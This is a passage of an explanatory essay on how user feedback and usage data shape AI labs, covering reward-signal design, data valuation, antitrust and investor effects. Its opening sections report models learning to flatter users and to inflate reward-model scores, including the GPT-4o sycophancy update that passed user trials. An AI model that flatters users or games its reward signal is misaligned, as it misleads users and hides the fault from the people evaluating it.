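Nie and colleagues on Meta's AI characters team tried to predict several user reactions, including whether a user would continue the chat within ten minutes, click a heart or click a thumbs-up. The team concluded that these signals were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning.

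One reason was the timing of the ratings. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a character's clarifying question, so the classifier learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. Users also clicked it at the end of a chat, while saying thanks and good night, which rewarded flattery. The balance of positive and negative ratings differed between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images, so the classifier could predict a rating from the type of chat without judging the answer. It also relied too much on how pleased the user had seemed before the answer.

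Rewards based on user feedback are hard to get right. For example, Cursor's reward led its model to ask too many clarifying questions, and Meta's thumbs-up classifier favoured too few, because neither measured whether a question was worth asking.

Meta ended up using predictions of thumbs-ups and continued chats only as an extra score when choosing which sample answers to train on. Its main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons of answers. Even so, a reward model trained on users' conversations rated the twelfth version of the characters above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but in live use, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Meta then decided to keep such win rates below 65%, since a higher rate suggested that the new model had learned to raise its reward-model score more than to satisfy users.

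OpenAI later had a similar but much more public problem. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users complained that the model had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* says the update added a reward based on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

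Ratings also helped the update pass its tests. OpenAI tries promising models on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-ups, their choices between answers and how they use the product. Some of OpenAI's testers thought the new model seemed slightly "off", but good results from the user trial persuaded the company to release it, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. If a model has learned to flatter users because training rewarded thumbs-ups, a test that counts thumbs-ups is unlikely to reveal the problem.

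OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That aim is sensible but difficult. Han and colleagues warn that outcomes such as whether a user returns are much harder to predict from a model's answers than whether the user reacts with a heart.

### Capability, fit and appeal

Feedback can make a model more capable, fit it better to what its users want, or just make it more appealing. Training can apparently make a model more appealing while making it worse at maths and code. Human judges preferred the seventh version of Meta's model for AI characters to GPT-4o in 46% of comparisons, up from 37% for the third version. But the seventh version scored 50.5% on a test of difficult maths, against 68.0% for the Llama model Meta built it from, and 66.6% on a programming test, against 86.0%. Meta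 had not yet released the characters to the public, so ratings from ordinary users can't explain the lower scores.

Heart reactions seem mainly to make a model more appealing. Training on them earned Meta AI more hearts and made it more cheerful, but lowered its helpfulness score. Complaints are better for fitting a model to a user's tastes. In one of Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B learned from a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, its answers suited that user better than the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's tastes in another run, the model soon reversed its style too. In both cases, the model had only learned what the user liked and hadn't become more capable.

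The best case that user feedback makes models more capable is in coding, where complaints are often about facts. If the shop developer says that refunds no longer work, she is reporting a fault that anyone could check, and a model that learns to avoid such faults is a better programmer. The measured gains are still modest, and most of the controlled experiments used small models far from the frontier. No frontier lab has published a comparison of its best model with and without user feedback, so the effect on frontier models could be larger or smaller.

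A thumbs-up for a pleasant answer mostly affects the lab's market position. It may help the lab keep its users, but there is little reason to think it speeds up the development of more powerful AI. For someone worried about the AI race, it may matter more that a rating can make the chat available for training even when the user has opted out.

A detailed correction to difficult technical work is more likely than a thumbs-up to affect the pace of AI development, though probably only slightly. Corrections are also much harder to withhold. The shop developer can easily ignore the thumbs-up button, but if she doesn't tell the agent about the problem with refunds, she will have to fix it herself.

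## How much one user's data adds

OpenAI comes close to posting a price for the kind of data the shop developer supplies. It doesn't train on API traffic by default, but since December 2024 it has given free tokens to some customers who agree to share theirs. The company planned to end the programme in April 2025 but extended it, according to OpenAI's *Good News! Extended*.

### What OpenAI gives for shared traffic

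Eligible organisations can use up to 1 million free tokens a day across OpenAI's larger models and 10 million across its smaller ones, according to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. For organisations in API usage tiers 1 and 2, the daily limits are 250,000 tokens for the larger models and 2.5 million for the smaller ones.

The allowance covers both the tokens a customer sends (input) and the tokens the model writes (output). OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the larger models in the offer, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so a million free tokens are worth between $4 and $20. A customer who sends three tokens for every one the model writes would get $8 of free usage a day, or $2,920 a year, by using the whole allowance every day.

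| Model | Free tokens a day | List value per day | List value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 million | $4 to $20 | $1,460 to $7,300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, tiers 1 and 2 | 250,000 | $1 to $5 | $365 to $1,825 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (smaller) | 10 million | $20 to $120 | $7,300 to $43,800 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (smaller) | 10 million | $2 to $12 | $730 to $4,380 |

OpenAI guaranteed Sol's promotional prices only until November 21, 2026. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists the earlier prices as $5 and $30. At those prices, the full allowance would be worth $5 to $30 a day.

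These sums are an upper limit on what OpenAI offers some developers for their traffic on each model. They don't measure what the data is worth. A developer who sends ten million tokens through Terra gets ten times the list value that another gets for sending the same text through Luna, but OpenAI has no obvious reason to value the text ten times as much.

List prices probably also overstate what the offer costs OpenAI. It sells Sol tokens at half price to customers who submit requests in batches, which suggests they cost no more than half the list price to produce. Some of the developers would never have bought the tokens anyway. The offer also brings in business, because customers need a positive account balance to use it and pay normal rates once they pass the limit. OpenAI could therefore find the programme worthwhile even if the data alone didn't cover its cost. But the data could also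 be worth far more than the tokens, since a buyer has no reason to pay more than sellers will accept.

### The billionth user

The marginal value of one user's data is how much it improves a model when the lab already has everyone else's. It is usually much lower than the average value, because the first data a model learns from helps far more than the last. *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage”* (Vincent and Hecht, 2021) lists studies that found these diminishing returns in machine translation, deep learning and recommender systems, among other areas.

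A common way to describe diminishing returns is a power law:

error = c × N^(−α)

Here N is the number of users whose data the lab trains on, c is a constant, and the exponent α (alpha) sets how quickly extra data reduces the error. If every user supplies the same amount of data, removing one user multiplies the error by (1 − 1/N)^(−α). For large N, this is about 1 + α/N, so removing one user raises the error by a fraction of roughly α/N.

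Suppose a lab trains on data from a billion users and α is 0.1. One user's data then reduces the error rate by one part in ten billion. If the model gets 10% of its answers wrong, that data prevents one mistake in every 100 billion answers. With a billion people each asking ten questions a day, the model would make one fewer mistake every ten days.

A large group has a much bigger effect. Under the same assumptions, the error would rise by 7% if half the users withdrew their data and by 26% if nine-tenths did.

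The example probably exaggerates one user's effect, because it assumes the model's errors depend only on user data. Language models also learn from public text, paid staff and synthetic tasks. A larger exponent would increase the effect, but an exponent of 0.5 would make it only five times as large.

Labs also filter sessions heavily. If a lab kept the data of one user in a thousand, chosen at random, each of those users would matter a thousand times more and the rest wouldn't matter at all, so a user's expected effect would be the same as if the lab kept everyone's data.

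A user matters more to a lab that has fewer users. With the same exponent, gaining one user lowers the error of a lab with 10 million users by a hundred times the percentage that losing one raises the error of a lab with a billion. Someone who switches from the big lab to the small one therefore narrows the gap mainly by helping the small lab. If the small lab is already at the frontier, this could also speed up the race slightly.

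Marginal value can miss a contribution when data overlaps. If two developers report the same rare bug, the lab loses nothing by deleting just one of the sessions, so each has a marginal value of zero, even though the model learned about the bug from them. Ghorbani and Zou's *Data Shapley* (2019) offers another measure, based on a method that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the profits of a joint effort. A piece of data's value is the average improvement it makes to the model when added, taken across every order in which the lab could have added the data. Each developer's session comes before the other's in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit.

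With the illustrative numbers above, an average user's Shapley value is about 70 times their marginal value, because it also counts the orders in which their data came early, when new data improved the model more. Calculating it exactly means training a model on every possible subset of the data, which is more than a billion models for 30 users. Researchers use approximations, but *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) points out that even these require a lot of computation when new data keeps arriving, as it does at an AI lab.

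Marginal value is the relevant measure for a user deciding whether to stop, because it estimates what would change if they did. Shapley values are better for dividing credit, or perhaps blame. Whether such tiny effects matter morally is a separate question.

### Why an expert's session may be worth more

Suppose a structural engineer notices that a chatbot has miscalculated the load on a beam, and explains the mistake. Suppose also that a thousand users bring the chatbot problems like this, while a billion ask for help with emails. If the power law applies to each topic separately, the engineer's data reduces the chatbot's error on structural problems by one part in ten thousand. One email user's data reduces its error on emails by one part in ten billion, a millionth as much.

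But very few people ask about beams. If the two topics follow the same curve and the lab counts every wrong answer equally, the engineer's session prevents only about four times as many mistakes as the email writer's. The engineer's session is far more valuable only if the lab cares more about technical answers than about emails. A frontier lab has good reason to, because businesses pay for technical work and a model that is good at it can help build the next model.

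This example assumes that the model learns each topic separately. In practice, a model that has learned physics and mathematics from other text may need little data from engineers.

### What happens when many users withdraw

Research on film recommendations provides some evidence of what happens when large groups withhold their data. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) used a million star ratings by 6,040 users of the website MovieLens. They removed the ratings of randomly chosen groups of users and retrained the recommender, repeating this 250 times for each group size.

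The researchers compared two kinds of protest. In a data strike, users delete their ratings but keep using the site as guests, so they see films ranked by average rating instead of personal recommendations. In the simulated boycott, users delete their ratings and leave. The researchers took the films each person had rated at least four stars and measured how many the recommender placed near the top of that person's list. For people who had left, all of these films counted as missed.

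With everyone's data, the recommender found 77.4% of these films. A strike by 30% of users, which withdrew only their data, reduced this to 76.7%, while a boycott by 30%, which also lost them as customers, reduced it to 53.9%.

The strike mattered more than this small drop suggests. Ranking films by average rating came within 1.4 percentage points of the full recommender, so a strike by 30% of users removed half the benefit of personalisation. A strike by 37.5% made the recommender no better than a simple method from 1999. Vincent and colleagues argue that these small differences can be worth a lot of money, citing Netflix's personalised recommendations, which reportedly brought in $1 billion.

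However, much of the damage was to the strikers' own recommendations. When 30% of users (1,800 people) went on strike, the others lost 25.4% of the benefit of personalisation. In a newer set of 20 million ratings, a 30% strike involved 41,400 people, but non-strikers lost only 4.2%. Matching the 25.4% loss took a strike by 77% of users. Vincent and colleagues suggest this is probably because a larger set contains the same patterns of taste many times over.

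For language models, the effect on non-strikers is more relevant. Someone who withholds their chats from training still gets answers from a model that learned from everyone else, so they don't lose out as a MovieLens striker does. A chatbot with a billion users would presumably be even harder to damage than the larger recommender. But a language model has much more to learn than people's taste in films, so the returns from more data might diminish more slowly.

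The researchers also simulated strikes by half of a particular group. When half of the horror fans withdrew, results for the other horror fans fell by 0.24%, compared with 0.03% for everyone else. A strike by half of the under-18s hurt other under-18s nine times as much as it hurt older users. A strike by half of the men affected men and women almost equally, probably because men had supplied three-quarters of the ratings.

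This gives some support to the engineer example, since data from a small group mattered most to people with similar needs. But the effects were tiny, and artists were an exception. When half of them withdrew, the others got slightly better recommendations. *Data Leverage* (2020), a framework for such protests, suggests that organisers could recruit particularly valuable contributors. A lab's most valuable contributors might be programmers and scientists, but many of them work under business contracts that already keep their data out of training.

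### Giving data to a rival

Users can give their data to a competitor instead of withholding it. Vincent and Hecht call this conscious data contribution. They simulated a large company with a full dataset and a small one that had only the data participating users gave it. They tested four tasks: predicting film ratings, predicting which items Pinterest users would interact with, classifying images, and detecting toxic comments. For each task, they retrained the models with between 1% and 50% of users taking part, and averaged the results over five random samples.

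The small company's score, used to compare tasks, was its model's improvement over a baseline divided by the large company's improvement. The baseline used very little or no data about the individual user. If the baseline got 50% of answers right, the small company 70% and the large company 100%, the score would be 20/50, or 0.4.

When 20% of users gave the small company their data, it scored at least 0.8 on all four tasks. In some cases, data from 5% of users was enough to bring it halfway to the large company's performance. The same results suggest that deletion is a weak form of protest, because about 80% of users would have to delete their data to bring the large company down to the level the small one reaches with data from 20%.

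Switching between frontier labs would probably have much less effect. The small company in the simulation started with almost nothing, whereas Anthropic and SpaceXAI already have strong models and plenty of data. The participants also handed over all their past data, while most people who switch chatbots probably bring only their future conversations. Finally, the small company was tested on people who had given it data, and a recommender would do much worse for new users, whose tastes it didn't know. This matters less for a language model that can follow written instructions.

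Two companies can also use copies of the same data, so users can help a rival without leaving the company they object to. This may suit someone who wants more competition in film recommendations, but a user who fears the AI race would be helping two labs instead of one.

### When learning from customers protects a leader

More users give an AI lab more data, which can improve its product and attract still more users. Economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright think people greatly overestimate this effect. Their 2023 paper, *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, models competition between companies that improve their products by learning from customers. The leader's advantage depends partly on the shape of the learning curve. If the curve flattens early, a rival can catch up with relatively few customers, but if it keeps rising, the leader's extra data continues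 to help.

If errors follow the power law from earlier with an exponent of 0.1, a lab with a tenth of the leader's users would make 26% more errors. That could lose the lab customers, but a better training method or more computing power might make up the difference.

Hagiu and Wright distinguish between learning across users, where one customer's data improves the product for others, and learning within one user's own history. Labs learn across users when they train on conversations, and a chatbot does something like within-user learning when it remembers a user's projects and preferences. Memory can keep someone from switching, because a rival would have to learn those details from scratch. But it mostly affects a lab's competitive position, since remembering one person's projects doesn't make the underlying model more capable.

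People may also choose a product before it is the best if they expect it to improve because others will use it. But Hagiu and Wright argue in *Data-enabled learning* that such effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects, such as those of a phone network, where every new subscriber is someone else to call.

Anthropic's history supports their scepticism. It became a frontier lab without training on consumer chats by default, so a large supply of them can't be essential. Other user data could still matter. Cursor's coding sessions, for example, may have been part of what SpaceX paid $60 billion for.

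### Search engines and the Google order

Search engines have learned from their users for much longer than chatbots have. When someone searches for a recipe and clicks the fourth result, the search engine gets a hint that it should rank that page higher. Vincent and colleagues note that Google trains its ranking system on such clicks. They also cite an experiment by McMahon and colleagues in which removing Wikipedia links made Google's results much less useful. This shows how much a search engine can depend on unpaid work, but that work was writing articles, and the experiment did not measure how much clicks contribute.

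A US court has decided that Google's data matters enough to competitors that Google must share some of it. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised online search, partly by paying phone makers to use its search engine by default. According to Sharma (2026) in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, Google must give qualified competitors access to its web index, the database of pages it searches. It must also share data on what people search for, how it ranks the results, and how people interact with them. The order lasts six years, but competitors get only a one-time snapshot of the search data, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*. They can also license some of Google's results to show their own users.

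The remedies took effect on February 3, 2026. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported that Google still hadn't had to hand over any data by late May, because a technical committee had yet to set privacy safeguards, licence terms and rules on who qualifies to receive it. Mehta refused to pause the order during Google's appeal, but only because any sharing was still months away. The government must give the court 45 days' notice before sharing starts, and Google can then ask again for a pause. The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027, according to *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026).

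Google and the government also disagree about whether AI companies should receive Google's data. Google wants the appeals court to exclude companies like OpenAI, arguing that they are already succeeding "without any need to free-ride on Google's success". In November 2026, the technical committee told Mehta that Google could license its results to AI companies while preventing "grounding", the use of search results to support a chatbot's answers (Koenig, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*, 2026). The European Commission went further in July 2026 and ordered Google to share search data with rivals, including AI services with a search function. Google has appealed against that order too, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026).

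Google may be right that AI companies don't need its data to train language models, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. A search engine needs new clicks because people keep searching for new things, and what it learns about one query may not help with another. A language model can apply what it learned from one coding problem to many others, so it may need fewer examples of each. But a coding session contains much more information than a click, including what went wrong and how the user wanted it fixed. The value of clicks to a search engine is therefore a poor guide to the value of chats to an AI lab, and could overstate or understate it.

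## How user counts and market share bring in capital and spur rivals

A person whose chats are never used for training still counts toward a lab's weekly users, and that count could affect the AI race. Investors may value a lab more highly because more people use it, which gives the lab more money for computing power and staff. A rival may also see the lab growing and work faster to keep up.

In ChatGPT's weekly user count, someone who asks one question counts as much as someone who uses it all day at work, so cutting back from daily to weekly use doesn't lower the count. OpenAI also rounds the figures it publishes, but each user still adds one to the published total on average. If OpenAI announces a new total only at every 100 million users, any one user has about a 1 in 100 million chance of tipping the count over the next threshold, which raises the published total by 100 million.

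### OpenAI's users and its valuation

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in November 2023 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users. The company has since published a new figure with most of its large funding rounds. *New funding to scale the benefits of AI* (OpenAI, 2024) gives the number of users before the sum raised. OpenAI promised better tools for its 500 million weekly users in *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025). It had over 900 million weekly users when it closed a much larger round on 31 March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

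The latest round is less certain because the reporting relies on Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reports that up to $9 billion more could follow. The nearest user count before that round is from OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*.

| Round | Weekly users | Money raised | Valuation | Valuation per weekly user |
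|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | over 250 million | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | about $630 |
| March 2025 | 500 million | $40 billion | $300 billion | $600 |
| March 2026 | over 900 million | $122 billion | $852 billion | about $950 |
| November 2026 | over 1 billion (in September) | $11 billion so far | $1.25 trillion | up to $1,250 |

Between October 2024 and March 2026, weekly users grew 3.6 times and the valuation grew 5.4 times, so investors weren't paying a fixed price per user. Revenue grew about sixfold over roughly the same period, from $1 billion a quarter at the end of 2024 to $2 billion a month. The valuation grew more in line with revenue than with users, but more users also bring in more revenue, and there are too few funding rounds to separate the effects of the two.

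In its public announcements, OpenAI has moved from citing ChatGPT's size alone to explaining how that size leads to business sales, though its private presentations to investors may differ. In March 2026 it called its consumer scale "the front door for enterprise usage" and said business customers already supplied more than 40% of revenue. User growth still matters in its planning. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar lists "user and workload growth" first among the evidence behind the company's investment decisions, ahead of business commitments and revenue.

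New users can also arrive too late to affect a funding round. On the day OpenAI announced the 2025 round, Altman said a million people had signed up in one hour, according to Axios' *OpenAI wins fresh funding — and momentum* (2025). Many of them presumably wanted the new image tool, which OpenAI had just made free. Investors had already agreed to the deal, so the surge could only have helped OpenAI raise later rounds.

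A better test came in April 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT had missed an internal target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. OpenAI had also missed several monthly sales targets in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI wasn't publicly traded, but its partners' shares fell. The Next Web reported drops of about 7% for CoreWeave, which supplies OpenAI with computing power, almost 10% for SoftBank, OpenAI's largest investor, and 7.7% for Oracle. Fortune (2026) reported a drop of roughly 5% for Oracle, but may have taken its figure earlier in the day.

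OpenAI dismissed the Journal's story as "prime clickbait", according to SiliconANGLE's *Chip stocks drop on report OpenAI missed ChatGPT growth targets* (2026). The falls in share prices are hard to interpret because investors learned that OpenAI had missed its user target and its sales targets at the same time. The Next Web thought investors cared mainly about whether OpenAI could pay for what it had ordered. That seems likely for Oracle, which had a $300 billion contract with OpenAI.

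Despite missing the target, OpenAI raised more money in November at a valuation 47% above March's, though below the $1.4 trillion it first sought, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026). Deutscher reports that growth slowed in the first half of the year and recovered after OpenAI released a better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June. Business sales more than doubled. ChatGPT kept gaining users during the slow months, so adding users wasn't enough to keep revenue growing quickly.

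### Web traffic in the dot-com boom

Investors in the late 1990s had a similar problem valuing internet companies, many of which had large audiences and no profits. Trueman, Wong and Zhang (2000), in *The Eyeballs Have It*, compared these companies' share prices with their accounts and web traffic. They found no significant positive link between net income and share price. Gross profit did help explain prices, and among companies with similar finances, those with more traffic tended to have higher share prices.

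Internet shares began to crash in spring 2000. In *A Rude Awakening* (2001), Demers and Lev studied consumer internet companies before and after the crash, using traffic measures such as how many people a site reached and how long they stayed. Traffic still helped explain share prices after the crash, but investors largely stopped treating advertising spending as an investment in future customers, as they had during the boom.

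Traffic can stay correlated with share prices even when the market value per visitor falls sharply. Suppose one website has 10 million visitors and is worth $5 billion, while another has 5 million and is worth $2.5 billion. Each is worth $500 per visitor. If both lose 80% of their value, that figure falls to $100, but the first is still worth twice as much as the second, so traffic predicts their relative values as well as before.

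These studies make it plausible that users raise an AI lab's valuation before they bring in any profit. But the studies found correlations, which could arise because a good product can attract both users and investors. They are also weak evidence of how much a free chatbot user is worth, since a visitor to a dot-com website cost far less to serve.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic has far fewer consumer users than OpenAI, but its listing raised nearly as much money as OpenAI's largest funding round. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Google's Gemini, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott said the listing would show whether investors saw AI as "a consumer story or an enterprise story".

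Investors had for some time backed Anthropic for its sales to businesses. They valued it at $183 billion in September 2025, when it still had to prove its appeal to consumers, according to Weber and Renbarger (2025) in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*. Subscriptions brought in only $789 million of its nearly $4.6 billion in revenue that year, while customers who paid by usage brought in about $3.8 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

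Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026 and sold shares at $83 each in November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, and a private placement with chip and cloud companies raised another $26 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that price the company was worth about $1.1 trillion based on issued shares, or $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which also counts shares promised to employees and others.

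Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion comes to about $68 billion a year, a figure that allows a rough comparison with OpenAI's funding round of the same month.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion | $1.5 trillion, fully diluted |
| Third-quarter revenue, annualised | $50 billion | $68 billion |
| Valuation divided by revenue | 25 | 22 |
| Revenue growth over a year | 77% | 1,127% |
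| Share of US internet users, 2026 forecast | 36.6% | 5.4% |

Investors paid about the same for a dollar of revenue at either company. Part of the small difference comes from accounting. Anthropic counts sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds in full and records the clouds' fees as a cost, whereas OpenAI's figure excludes such fees. Anthropic's fees were about 8% of its revenue in 2025, and subtracting the same share from the revenue figure used here would raise its ratio of valuation to revenue to about 24.

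Investors usually pay more for faster growth, and Anthropic was growing much faster than OpenAI, so something else must have kept their multiples similar. Investors may have valued OpenAI's hundreds of millions of free users, from whom it might later earn more. They may also have seen Anthropic's growth as less secure, since a quarter of its 2025 revenue had come from two customers, as The Indian Express reported. Private and stock-market investors may also simply have judged differently.

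Share prices were too volatile to support a precise estimate, since their swings would hide any likely effect of Claude's user numbers. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, valuing the company at around $2 trillion (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Five days later they were trading at $82.78, and the company had lost about half a trillion dollars in value during a wider fall in technology shares (The Straits Times, *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*). The price later recovered to about $110 (AskTraders, *Anthropic Shares Trade 32% Above $83 IPO Price*).

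Anthropic's listing shows that a lab can raise very large sums without a large free audience. Free-user counts probably still matter to investors in OpenAI, which plans to earn money from those users through subscriptions and advertising. They matter much less to investors in a company that sells mainly to businesses.

### What the money buys

Funding rounds now include access to computing power. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from SoftBank and $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, along with an arrangement to use Nvidia systems drawing 2 gigawatts for training and 3 gigawatts for inference. About $18 billion of OpenAI's 2025 round was meant for Stargate, its data-centre venture with SoftBank and Oracle, according to Entrepreneur. A high valuation also helps with hiring, because labs pay staff partly in shares. Anthropic let employees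 other than its founders sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day of trading.

In March 2026, investors put $122 billion into OpenAI for about 14% of the company, valuing it at an average of $950 per weekly user. If one more weekly user raised the valuation by that average, and OpenAI still sold the same share of itself, it would raise about $136 more. This rough estimate is probably far too high for someone who never pays, because the average includes subscribers and business users, who supply most of the revenue, and attributes the whole value of OpenAI's research, staff and technology to users.

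More money doesn't always speed up a lab's progress straight away, because data centres and chips take years to order and build. A lab can have plenty of cash and still be short of computing power. As thezvi points out, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had about $131 billion of it.

Investors' money lets a lab make commitments that are hard to reverse. Anthropic has agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due within a year, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic must pay much of this even if customers use Claude less than expected, so it has a strong reason to keep its models ahead of its rivals'.

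Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew the opposite conclusion after the listing. He promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to make its systems safe, and said its stronger finances increased its resolve, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A lab with a large reserve can afford to pause for a few months, but a long pause would be much harder to afford with those bills coming due.

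### Two code reds

The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released on 30 November. A code red is an internal emergency in which staff drop other work to deal with a threat. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later said he hadn't issued it himself, but he moved teams onto AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. The Times also reported plans for a "green lane" to speed up approval of new AI products and a review of how much risk the company would accept.

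User numbers probably mattered a lot in this case. Google had shown its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had been cautious about releasing it to the public. It already knew that such a system was possible, and it learned from ChatGPT's growth that people wanted one. ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. These people might have been leaving Google Search, which brings in most of Google's advertising revenue. But Google also had to consider Microsoft, which was investing billions of dollars in OpenAI and adding OpenAI's technology to the Bing search engine.

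OpenAI declared its own code red three years later. In a memo at the start of December 2025, which the Wall Street Journal and The Information reported, Altman told staff to focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. OpenAI put off work on advertising and on agents for shopping and health. Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier, and it beat OpenAI's models on many tests. Gemini's audience had also grown, from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October.

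The timing suggests that the better model was the immediate cause. OpenAI had known about Gemini's growing audience since at least October, but it declared the emergency only after Gemini 3 came out. Altman told CNBC on 11 December that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's figures less than he had feared. So he seems to have acted because he expected a better model to take users away, before many had left.

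It's also unclear how much either alarm accelerated frontier research. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo, but its executives said they had been working on the model for months. Much of the work Altman ordered would have made ChatGPT more pleasant to use without making the underlying model much more capable. Google's alarm probably had a larger effect, because it turned a cautious company with enormous resources into a direct competitor.

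In both cases, the company that raised the alarm was the market leader, and a challenger was gaining on it. Someone who moves from ChatGPT to a smaller rival to slow the race may therefore help speed it up, because visible shifts of that kind alarmed Google and OpenAI. But two cases are too few to establish a rule, and a leader can also lose business customers without losing its consumer audience. OpenAI missed its sales targets in early 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in coding and business sales, and OpenAI's own coding tools contributed to its recovery later that year. Throughout, ChatGPT had many times more users than Claude.

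### How outsiders estimate market share

Labs choose when to publish their user totals, so most comparisons rely on outside estimates. Similarweb, a web analytics firm, extrapolates from samples of internet traffic. Sensor Tower and Apptopia make similar estimates for phone apps. Other firms survey people or companies.

Their methods can give very different results for the same two products. Similarweb put Claude's traffic at 2% of ChatGPT's in 2025, according to Mediafax's Romanian news report *Anthropic explodează*. Emarketer forecast that Claude would have about 15% as many American users as ChatGPT in 2026. Claude grew in between, but the two figures also measure different things. Someone who opens ChatGPT thirty times a month and Claude once counts as one user of each but gives ChatGPT thirty times the traffic. People who use both are counted in both user totals, so the forecast percentages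 aren't shares of a single whole.

Among businesses, the order was reversed by late 2025. Anthropic had 32% of the market by usage, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). These figures match a 2025 estimate by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and so stands to gain if the company looks successful.

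Heavy users can also make a small product look large. If the shop developer's coding agent uses a million tokens on Claude in a day, while ten of her friends use a thousand each on ChatGPT, ChatGPT has 91% of the users and Claude has 99% of the tokens. An investor in advertising would care about the share of users, and a cloud company would care about the share of tokens.

Labs choose the measures that favour them. In March 2026 OpenAI said people spent four times as long in ChatGPT as in the next largest AI app, and four times as long as in all other AI apps combined. Taken literally, these figures would mean people spent almost no time in any AI app except ChatGPT and the next largest. Rounding might account for some of this, but OpenAI didn't explain its method.

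A product can also gain users while its market share falls. Supporters of the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT said its market share had dropped from 69% to 45% in a year. These figures appear to be Apptopia's estimates of ChatGPT's share of daily chatbot app users on American phones. Over about the same time, ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide rose from 400 million to 900 million. If the share and user figures described the same group of people, the whole market would have grown to about 3.5 times its earlier size.

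### The QuitGPT boycott

The QuitGPT boycott began in early 2026. Its organisers objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group supporting Donald Trump, and to the US immigration agency's use of a screening tool built on ChatGPT. The boycott became much more prominent at the end of February, when the US government broke with Anthropic because the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

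The campaign claimed more than 1.2 million participants around that time. It counted people who signed up on its website, shared its message or cancelled subscriptions, so the number who left ChatGPT is unknown and was probably smaller. Even if all 1.2 million had left, ChatGPT's weekly users would have fallen by 0.13%. ChatGPT had grown from 700 million weekly users in August 2025 to 900 million in late February, according to PPC Land (2026), or about a million a day. At that rate, it would have replaced all 1.2 million in one or two days.

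The revenue loss could have been proportionally larger. If every participant had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $24 million a month, or 1.2% of its revenue. But most participants probably weren't paying, since only about one in 18 ChatGPT users was a consumer subscriber.

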